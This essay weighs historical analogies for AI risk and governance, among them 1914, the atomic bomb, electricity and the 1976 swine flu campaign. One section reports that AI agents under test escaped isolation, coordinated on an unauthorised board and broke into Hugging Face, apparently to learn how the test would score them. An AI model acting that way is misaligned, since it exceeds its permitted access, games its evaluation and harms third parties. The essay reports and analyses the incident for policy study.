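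Lebow found that leaders in 1914 tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else, which gives some reason to question officials who say they have no choice. A government that makes this mistake will think it cannot stop but its rival easily could, and will take the rival's failure to stop as proof of hostility. Before August 2026, an AI company could have made the same argument about its competitors, and it would have been wrong about what at least one of them was willing to do. States have sometimes held back too. In the last days of July 1914, France knew that Germany was preparing for war, and the French commander was telling the cabinet what France would lose with each day of delay, but France still let Germany move first and take responsibility for doing so.

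## Listing likenesses and differences, with the atomic bomb as the example

Comparisons with 1914 depend on a few mechanisms, which a reader can check one at a time. The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb combines many more claims. Both technologies came out of basic research, both have civilian and military uses, rival powers want both, and some people think either could end civilisation. Readers can easily accept the whole comparison because one part fits, or reject it because another part doesn't.

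### Neustadt and May's procedure

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised American presidents, and the historian Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history more carefully. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) grew out of that teaching. They had found that people in government tend to seize on a past case early in a crisis and then argue from it. When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, for example, President Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where aggressors had gone unpunished in the 1930s. Korea resembled those cases in that an army had crossed a border, but it differed in that it had been a single country until 1945 and both of its governments claimed the whole of it.

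Neustadt and May's remedy is quick enough to do on a sheet of paper:

1. Divide what people say about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they merely presume.
2. List the likenesses and differences between the present and the past case, before anyone argues from it.
3. Ask how the situation arose.

For the last step they borrow a rule from Avram Goldberg, a supermarket executive who preferred to ask "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?" Officials who start from the problem tend to turn to whatever solution is already popular, while a story with dates in it lets them see who wanted what, and when that changed.

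Applied to AI in late 2026, the first step gives something like this:

- **Known:** One Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips. Private companies lead AI development in the United States. In July, AI agents belonging to one of them, OpenAI, broke into another company's systems.
- **Unclear:** How far Chinese developers lag behind, and how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI.
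- **Presumed:** A lead of a few months would let one country dominate another, and China's leaders believe this too.

Many of the warnings people take from nuclear history depend on the last group, the presumptions. Neustadt and May suggest asking what new fact would overturn each one. Here, it could be that a country gained a lead of several months and got little from it.

The third step brings out a difference that a list could easily miss: nuclear history has a clear before and after, in the summer of 1945, but AI could change a great deal without such a moment. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear that Germany would build them first. It had one product, one customer and an obvious finishing point. AI companies have been selling chatbots to the public since 2022, and they have no agreed finishing point.

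### Which likenesses matter

A long list of differences can still leave out the one that matters. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) helps to identify it. In her theory, people comparing two cases give most weight to relations that form a connected system, especially a causal one. Her standard example compares an atom to the solar system. The sun attracts the planets and is much heavier than they are, and together these facts explain why the planets go round it. The sun is also hot and yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus of an atom is, because heat and colour play no part in explaining the orbits.

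Many of the popular likenesses between AI and the bomb are irrelevant to the question the analogy is meant to answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, mention an interviewer who asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who came to be haunted by his creation. Even if Hassabis comes to regret his work, his regret won't help us judge whether a treaty on AI could succeed.

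Compare the reasoning behind the international effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading:

- A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can produce.
- The countries that can produce them agree to supply only buyers who accept inspection.
- Inspectors check that nobody has diverted the material into weapons.
- So countries can share nuclear power without handing out bombs.

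If the first line is false, the rest fails. But a difference between two cases undermines only the inferences that rely on it. The argument that rivals hurry because each fears the other will finish first doesn't rely on uranium, so it is unaffected by whether AI depends on a scarce material.

### The bomb and AI side by side

The table applies this test to five questions that come up in most discussions of the comparison.

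| Question | Atomic bomb | AI | Inference that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | Governments, beginning with a secret wartime project | Mostly competing private companies | A government can stop the work by cancelling its own programme |
| What materials limit it? | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips and electricity, but anyone can copy a finished model | Whoever controls the material controls the spread |
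| How visible is it? | Large plants, and test explosions that others can detect | Large data centres, but outsiders can't see what the software in them does | Inspectors can check a treaty by counting and weighing |
| Does one use show the danger? | Largely, since Hiroshima showed what the weapon does | Probably not, since the possible harms are varied and people can dispute the cause | Everyone will agree about the danger after one disaster |
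| Who profits? | Contractors, on government money | Shareholders, employees and lenders | Stopping would cost nobody but the state |

None of these differences weakens the argument about rivalry. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon has a reason to hurry, whether a ministry or a company is building it. The differences are a much bigger problem for proposals that copy nuclear institutions.

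Some entries are also less clear-cut than they look. People often add a sixth row for the hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which they say nuclear technology has and AI lacks. The nuclear historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, objects that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay. Governments drew it through years of political and technical bargaining. If she is right, AI's lack of an obvious line today is a reason to expect a long negotiation, but not a failed one.

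### Chips as a substitute for uranium

Horowitz and Kahn, of the University of Pennsylvania and Georgetown University, make the best-known case against the nuclear comparison. They name three differences: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it needs no material that suppliers can reliably withhold, and its strategic value rises gradually.

The second difference most weakens the argument for non-proliferation. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. That looks like an even tighter bottleneck than uranium. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, better algorithms get more out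 of weaker chips, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own.

Some of the researchers in Hatz's review of the nuclear literature still think that chips are the best thing to control. Sastry and colleagues point out that hardware is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain, unlike data or algorithms. They accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear history has no equivalent to releasing a trained model, which people can then copy without any special material. Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear treaties, thinks the problems of verification for AI may be no worse than those inspectors have already handled, provided work on the methods starts early.

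The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and they ask what it should do with that time. So chips can support an argument for delaying a rival's access to a technology, but not for denying it permanently.

Their point about gradual value is harder to judge. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the value of AI, like that of aircraft carriers or electricity, depends on how good it is and how much of it a country has. A treaty that separates countries with AI from those without it would therefore make little sense. But Horowitz and Kahn add that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage. They fairly call this idea ambiguous and unproven, but their argument is still much stronger for the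 AI of 2025 than for the future systems people usually have in mind when they compare AI to the bomb.

They would prefer to use institutions like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common safety standards for a technology that nearly every country uses. That is also a historical analogy, and it needs the same lists of likenesses and differences. One difference is that airlines and governments all want planes to arrive safely, but a government may want AI in order to harm a rival.

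### What happened after Hiroshima

In a common version of nuclear history, the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 shocked the world into controlling the bomb. People who accept this version tend to conclude either that governments won't act on AI until it causes a comparable disaster, or that AI will be properly controlled after one.

Röhrlich calls the story too simple. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the weapons from spreading. More than a decade passed before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he wanted safety, but he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable, draw attention away from weapons, and shape the new international order. Governments eventually adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not necessarily the most reliable.

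The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took even longer, coming into force 25 years after the bombings, in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think it became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. That would make shared vulnerability the decisive cause, rather than the shock of the bombings.

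The controls worked better than many people expected. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) recalls that President Kennedy thought 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have been able to make or acquire them, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, gave its weapons up. The treaty may not be the only reason, since some countries might have decided against a bomb anyway.

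The history after Hiroshima is therefore a more complicated precedent for AI than those who cite it may realise. Governments took a long time to agree and did so when it suited the two strongest powers, yet the result was much better than forecast.

### The forty-three nuclear studies

Researchers have drawn many other lessons from the bomb, and Hatz's review is the best guide to them. To find the works, she searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language publications that combined nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. She sorted the 43 that qualified into four problem areas:

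- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project in spite of its security. He concludes that a company can't put off its safety research until just before it builds powerful AI, because rivals will be too close behind.
- **International security.** Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory of mutually assured destruction. Under their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres, and so might not try.
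- **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of them stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety rules.** Nuclear operators must demonstrate that they keep certain risks below a fixed threshold. Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to do the same.

The last area depends least on the comparison with the bomb. It draws on nuclear power stations, aircraft and medicines, and its proposals would make sense even if AI had no military use.

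Hatz answers the objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare by arguing that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, which help people describe how the new case differs. It can help people avoid policies that failed, or that succeeded for reasons that don't apply to AI. And it can make radical ideas respectable, since the American government once proposed something as ambitious as the Baruch Plan.

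This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't make any forecast about AI more reliable. A nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it fits AI, so no result could show that the comparison was unhelpful. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or that did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case. Work by someone who studied the history and found no lessons in it would be unlikely to appear among the 43. The review shows how researchers who find the comparison useful have used it, but it can't show how often the comparison is useful.

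To avoid relying on a single case, Vermeer's RAND study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how governments and industry had managed them, but also because they differ so much from one another. In all four, it mattered whether people agreed on norms, whether there were physical things to control, and how governments worked with private companies.

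He concludes that the best model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it poses serious and widespread risks, needs enormous resources, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the looser arrangements that grew up around the internet may be enough. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the better model. Policymakers can use these conditions to decide what to watch. His conclusion also allows for different AI systems needing different models at the same time.

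### Ferguson's case for arms control

In 2026 three historians argued publicly over the nuclear comparison, sometimes in response to one another. Ferguson relies on it most. In his Hoover paper he writes that we are entering a period like the one between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Anthropic thought others would match the model within six to 18 months, and until then China would have reason to fear an attack that it could not answer.

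Ferguson worries that China might therefore act first and gain control of TSMC, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan. He wants the two governments to agree on arms control and use their joint lead to stop such models from spreading.

The analogy is weaker at the step from fear to negotiation. Ferguson himself notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up, yet he thinks China needs to talk now because it is behind. The precedent is therefore evidence against his proposal, unless some difference between the cases explains why the weaker side would do the opposite this time. The difference he offers is that Washington shows less self-restraint today than it did under Truman, so China is in more danger than the Soviet Union was. But Stalin also faced an American monopoly on a terrifying weapon, and he responded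 by building his own. He also blockaded West Berlin during the same period, which makes the 1940s a better precedent for Ferguson's fears about Taiwan than for his hopes of a treaty.

The length of the lead matters as well. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. A six-month monopoly would give the leader less time to exploit it and the other side less reason to risk a war rather than wait.

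Ferguson ends by asking whether people have built more nuclear warheads or nuclear power stations. The world has about 12,300 warheads and 436 reactors. He argues that people put a dangerous technology to destructive use first and most. But comparing the two counts means little, because a warhead sits in storage while a reactor can supply a city with electricity for decades. He has better evidence that nuclear power has been a disappointment: its share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 per cent in 1996 to 8.6 per cent in 2022. It isn't clear that this pattern carries over to AI, whose commercial uses already far outnumber its military ones.

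### Garton Ash and an AI Hiroshima

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, is more than 90 per cent sure that AI will cause some sort of disaster. The British think tank Chatham House had argued that governments would coordinate only after a major crisis. Garton Ash writes, "An AI Hiroshima? We should be so lucky," because he thinks even Chatham House's view is too optimistic.

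One reason he gives is that a handful of states controlled nuclear weapons, whereas AI is like ten Manhattan Projects run by companies in fierce competition. He adds that the United States and China are competing for power, with no obvious equivalent of mutually assured destruction to restrain them, and that an AI disaster would not affect every country, company and person equally.

The last reason is the weakest, because Hiroshima did not affect everyone equally either. The bombs fell only on Japan, which was not one of the leading powers behind the later agreements. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right about the non-proliferation treaty, agreement depends on whether each leading power believes it could be the next victim. An AI disaster in one country might persuade them of that, or they might blame it on each other's carelessness.

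Hendrycks and colleagues would dispute the claim about mutually assured destruction, since sabotage of data centres is meant to replace it. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, so each side knows what would bring retaliation. But a government would find it much harder to tell when a rival was about to build superintelligence, so it might strike too early or too late.

### Testing Garton Ash against the Hugging Face break-in

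The closest thing to a trial of Garton Ash's prediction began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test would score them.

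Garton Ash cites the break-in as evidence of what AI agents will do. He published his column on 22 August, before most of the political response, so that response is a fair test of his reasoning.

OpenAI and later Anthropic paused some of their training. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). On 25 September the American government announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to it (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026), and on the same day Trump promised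 never to "stifle" AI.

Not all of this was a reaction to the break-in. The dialogue with China came out of a summit that also dealt with trade and military matters. By then Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, and other companies' agents had also broken out of their tests. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had begun a separate inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so that inquiry can't count as a response.

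The record up to early October fits what Garton Ash expected from governments. They talked, but neither the accord nor the dialogue bound anyone to a limit on AI. He was less accurate about companies, because competition did not stop OpenAI from halting work it cared about.

But the break-in, unlike Hiroshima, killed nobody, and most people could ignore it. That governments did little after a minor incident is weak evidence about what they would do after a catastrophe. Near misses are relevant too. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought both superpowers close to a war that would have destroyed them, and within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They responded much faster than they had to Hiroshima, even though nobody had used a nuclear weapon in the crisis. An AI incident that frightened Washington and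 Beijing equally might prompt more action than a worse one that harmed only one of them.

### Tooze on comfort and money

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts historical analogies in general. He thinks people who feel uncertain reach for a historical parallel with a reassuring ending, which they usually leave unstated. Fascism lost, and governments managed the last nuclear arms race, so calling a danger a new version of either implies that it will end well too. He notices that people talk about the Manhattan Project more readily than about Hiroshima. In his view, relying on such parallels leads people to underestimate both how dangerous and how new the present is.

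Tooze may be right about the examples he chooses. But people also cite Europe in 1914, which ended in catastrophe, and neither Ferguson nor Garton Ash uses nuclear history to comfort anyone. Tooze describes a habit to watch for, not a property of analogies in general. A better version of his complaint is that everyone who writes about the Cold War knows the superpowers avoided a nuclear war, and may think of that as the natural outcome. Someone who uses the episode as a guide to AI should allow that it may have been luck.

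Tooze also identifies a difference in funding that has practical consequences. In his *Financial Times* column, he criticises the White House for linking its AI programme to the Manhattan Project. The state paid for the bomb and ran the work. Technology companies first funded AI from their cash reserves, but it now depends increasingly on Wall Street, and its leading figures are business people with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe, many people immediately suspected them of wanting regulations that would protect their position.

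In the 1940s, by contrast, the chemical company DuPont took a profit of one dollar for building and running the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant. Tooze quotes a colleague, Esteban Actis, as saying that stopping the project in 1942 would have had no noticeable effect on the US economy, whereas stopping the AI boom now would bring the economy down.

Governments' control of the bomb therefore doesn't show that they can control AI in the same way. A politician who tried to halt AI would put many voters' pensions and shares at risk. Short pauses are still possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both managed them in 2026, but nobody knows how investors would react to a long one.

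The difference is also smaller if we compare AI with the later arms race instead of the Manhattan Project. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s prices, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. So some people did profit from the nuclear arms race and lobby to continue it, but they depended on public spending, which Congress could cut.

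Railways are a closer match for AI than the atomic bomb is on the question of who profits. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* reports an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres will reach 10.3 trillion dollars between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of national income a year. Railway building took 2.24 per cent a year between 1870 and 1890. The railways opened up the American west, but they also brought financial panics in 1873, 1893 and 1896, and railway owners used their wealth to bribe politicians. Someone worried about the political power of AI companies could learn more from this history than from the history of the bomb.

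### Electricity instead of the bomb

Choosing a different historical analogy can change the forecast even when the facts about AI stay the same. The usual alternative to the bomb is electricity. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses it to work out how AI might affect military power.

They class both as general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and brings its full benefits only when other things change around it. The electrification of factories is the standard example. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its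 full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

Ding and Dafoe find the same delay in armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Submarines, which have few uses, spread much faster. The American navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them.

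They also argue that electricity favoured countries with a strong electrical industry. Before the First World War, Russia's submarines were nearly a match for Britain's, but its military communications were far worse. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and many Russian orders went out unencrypted, so the Germans could follow them. The Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners. The comparison with submarines is a clever way to rule out the explanation that Russia was simply bad at adopting new weapons, but it covers only two countries and two technologies, so it can't rule out much else.

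Ding and Dafoe therefore doubt that AI will transform armies quickly or let a rising power leap ahead of the United States. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about the economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but over decades, because companies have to turn better models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up these later stages. They would rather make society resilient to AI's harms than try to stop the technology from spreading.

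| Fact | Seen as a new atomic bomb | Seen as a new electricity |
|---|---|---|
| American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones | A brief monopoly that could provoke a war | A small lead that matters less than skills and industry |
| Private companies build AI and sell it to the public | A dangerous weapon in the wrong hands | The ordinary way for a technology to spread |
| Models improve every few months | Governments have very little time | The main economic effects may still be decades away |
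| Anyone can download some of the models | Proliferation | Adoption |

People who agree on the source case can still disagree about the forecast. Horowitz, like Ding and Dafoe, calls AI a general-purpose technology. In 2018 he suggested that it might spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gap between them, whereas Ding and Dafoe expect it to favour countries with the strongest industrial base. They disagree partly about what counts as having a technology, since an army that can buy a dynamo in a day may still need twenty years to train enough electricians.

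A forecaster can use the bomb as a guide to some effects of AI and electricity as a guide to others, depending on whether the effect has to wait for society to reorganise. Higher productivity and a more effective army have to wait, so electricity is the better guide to those. Cyberattacks can happen without that delay. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a single company's tests, and society didn't have to reorganise before Mythos could find a flaw that programmers had missed for 27 years. Even if AI is adopted gradually over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a single system can do this kind of harm as soon as it exists.

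Unlike a dynamo, which could not design the new factory, AI could also shorten the delay, because it may be able to help a company rewrite its software and plan its reorganisation. How much this would help depends on what caused the delay. AI might supply missing skills, but it is less likely to overcome resistance from people who stand to lose from the change. The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board, and a better radio would have threatened it more.

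## Counting false alarms as well as missed disasters

People looking for a precedent for an AI disaster naturally choose episodes that ended in disaster. Historians have written many books about the summer of 1914, but few people write about the summer of 1910, when Europe had much the same alliances and no general war. Choosing cases because of how they ended is called selection on the outcome, and it hides how often the same warning signs were not followed by disaster.

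Selecting historical cases by their outcome can mislead in either direction. Someone who studies only disasters will find that experts usually failed to see them coming, while someone who studies only failed prophecies will find that people who predict doom are usually wrong. Both findings may be right, but neither set of cases shows how seriously to take a warning about AI.

### Calm and alarm, with and without a disaster

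Every past case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether people were calm or alarmed beforehand and whether a disaster followed.

| | Disaster followed | No disaster followed |
|---|---|---|
| Calm beforehand | The war of 1914, which investors did not expect until late July | Most other summers; the start of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 |
| Alarm beforehand | The Second World War; the Covid pandemic, after years of warnings from epidemiologists | Swine flu in the United States in 1976; the famines that Paul Ehrlich expected in the 1970s |

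The group at the top right is by far the largest, and it leaves the least trace. The start of the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together, left more of a trace than most because a man in Hawaii sued to prevent it, thinking it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had good grounds for thinking the machine safe, and it caused no disaster.

Where a case belongs depends on whose expectations we use and from what date. The First World War goes at the top left if we use investors' expectations in June 1914, but at the bottom left if we use those of Friedrich Engels, who predicted the war in 1887.

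Nobody has counted all the real cases, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 5 per cent of periods end in disaster, and that experts are calm before 80 per cent of disasters and before 95 per cent of quiet periods. Out of 10,000 periods, we would expect this:

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 400 | 9,025 | 9,425 |
| Alarm | 100 | 475 | 575 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

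When experts are calm, the risk of disaster is 400 out of 9,425, or about 4.2 per cent, only slightly below the overall risk of 5 per cent. When they are alarmed, it is 100 out of 575, or about 17 per cent.

In this example, an alarm more than triples the risk of disaster, but someone who studied only the disasters or only the alarms could miss this. Experts had been calm before four out of five of the disasters, so a person who looked only at those cases might conclude that calm is a bad sign. Looking only at the alarms, the same person would find that more than four out of five were false and might conclude that alarm means nothing.

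Calm is a warning only if experts are calm more often before disasters than before quiet periods, and even then the warning may be very weak. Experts in this example are calm nearly all the time, so even if they had been calm before every disaster, their calm would raise the estimated risk only from 5 per cent to about 5.2 per cent. The calm of 1914 is therefore a reason not to take much comfort from calm about AI, but not a reason to be alarmed by it.

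Experts may also look calmer than they are. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, explains this with a 1968 psychology experiment. By his account, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five out of eight groups of three failed to react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People in a group each try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried. If AI researchers behave like this, the calm of a hundred researchers is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate opinions would be.

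Yudkowsky concluded that people would always fear looking foolish if they treated advanced AI as imminent. That now looks too strong, because by September 2026 even the heads of AI companies were openly worried, although people still disagreed about how close the danger was.

### Breakthroughs that looked far away

In the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that major inventions often still seem decades away when they are less than five years off, even to the people who go on to build them. His examples are Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright. All three made discouraging remarks, but the originals are less damning than the retellings.

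In September 1933 Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to The Times. In Nature's account he called such hopes "the merest moonshine", and in Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), a short cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, he said experiments had proved them to be moonshine.

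When Rutherford dismissed the prospect of energy from atoms, he was discussing a new machine that fired protons at them, according to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. He was right about that method, because although a single proton could release more energy than it carried, the process on average used more energy than it produced. Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford was dismissing energy from nuclear fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938.

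The historian John Jenkin goes further and suggests that Rutherford knew neutrons might work better, and that he deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapons it could lead to. If so, the remark wasn't an honest forecast. Rutherford's private fears are hard to prove, but a similar doubt applies to anyone with a reason to make a technology sound distant or close.

The same month, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. A neutron would split an atom, releasing more neutrons that would split more atoms. People who describe Szilard as a lone visionary ignored by the experts often leave out that he lost faith too, although he was the person best placed to see the breakthrough coming. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he dropped the idea after years of failing to find an element that would work. On 21 December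 1938, just as the breakthrough arrived, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Early in January he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal before the end of the month.

Szilard wanted to keep the work secret from Germany, so he asked another physicist, Isidor Rabi, to speak to Fermi. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

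Yudkowsky restates this as Fermi being 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is fair, but the wording makes Fermi sound more stubborn than he was. He had thought of the possibility independently of Szilard and had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington. He also gave his estimate before anyone had done the crucial experiment. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, records that in March 1939 separate experiments by Szilard and Fermi both showed uranium giving off about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi then worked on the chain reaction and achieved one in December 1942.

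One such forecast can't show that Fermi was a bad judge, since things with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. His doubts about a weapon lasted longer. Byers reports in *Fermi and Szilard* (2002) that Szilard came to believe a bomb was possible about two years before Fermi did. Yudkowsky adds that in 1940 Fermi thought useful power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but says he has lost the source.

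We know of the conversation from Szilard's account, which appeared almost thirty years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells it on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rabi's answer is more useful for thinking about AI than Fermi's number, because it would have been just as sensible if the uranium had released no neutrons.

Wilbur Wright's remark is also a recollection. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* traces it to a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Elsewhere, Wilbur remembered saying that it would not happen within their lifetime, and Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. The brothers had just had a discouraging season with their gliders, although they had broken the distance record. Wilbur seems to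 have made a pessimistic prediction that year, but the figure of fifty years is uncertain.

Outsiders could be much further off. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* quotes a 1903 newspaper article, published 69 days before the Wrights flew, which suggested that a flying machine might take between one and ten million years.

These cases are enough to show that an inventor can be two or three years from success without knowing it. To show that "it's decades away" is worthless as a forecast, Yudkowsky would also have to look at how often people said this and were right. He accepts that they often were, and that people said powered flight was decades away when it really was. But he claims that an expert who can't see how to build something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

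This may well be true of experts who are stuck, but four famous surprises aren't enough to show it. A reader in a MetaFilter thread about the essay raised the opposite kind of case, complaining that people had been predicting AI within ten years since before the reader was born.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests showed that he and other soldiers had caught a strain related to one found in pigs. Scientists thought the same kind of virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

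Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and the virus did not spread beyond the base. In December the government halted the campaign because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in total.

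Richard Neustadt and Ernest May used the episode to teach officials about the danger of arguing from one vivid case. The memory of 1918 was so terrible that officials overlooked other possible comparisons, including the much milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. And a virus that spreads among recruits in crowded winter barracks may not spread far elsewhere.

But acting on a false alarm can still be the right decision. A pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 would have killed about 1.4 million people in the larger population of 1976. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of one was 2 per cent and that vaccination would have halved the deaths. The campaign would then have saved 14,000 lives on average, against several hundred cases of an illness from which most people recover. On those numbers, Ford would have been right to act, even though there was a 98 per cent chance that the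 alarm would prove false.

Ford's advisers could still have offered him a better plan, which was to make the vaccine and store it until a second outbreak appeared. This would have cost about the same and injured nobody. Officials feared that the flu would spread faster than clinics could give injections, so waiting was also risky. But they decided to make the vaccine and use it in a single step, and never agreed on a point at which they would reconsider. Anyone who proposes to act on a warning about AI can avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would justify each further step or justify stopping.

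### Failed prophecies

The political scientist John Mueller thinks that fear of AI belongs with a long series of mistaken fears. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists confident warnings that proved wrong. After the Second World War, the American ambassador Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Instead, the Cold War ended with almost no fighting.

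Grew and Morgenthau left no room for error in their predictions and were wrong, which is strong evidence against certainty. Some of Mueller's other examples are less clear. He quotes a British prime minister as saying that European civilisation would be wiped out "when the next war comes", and connects this prediction to the poison gas of the First World War.

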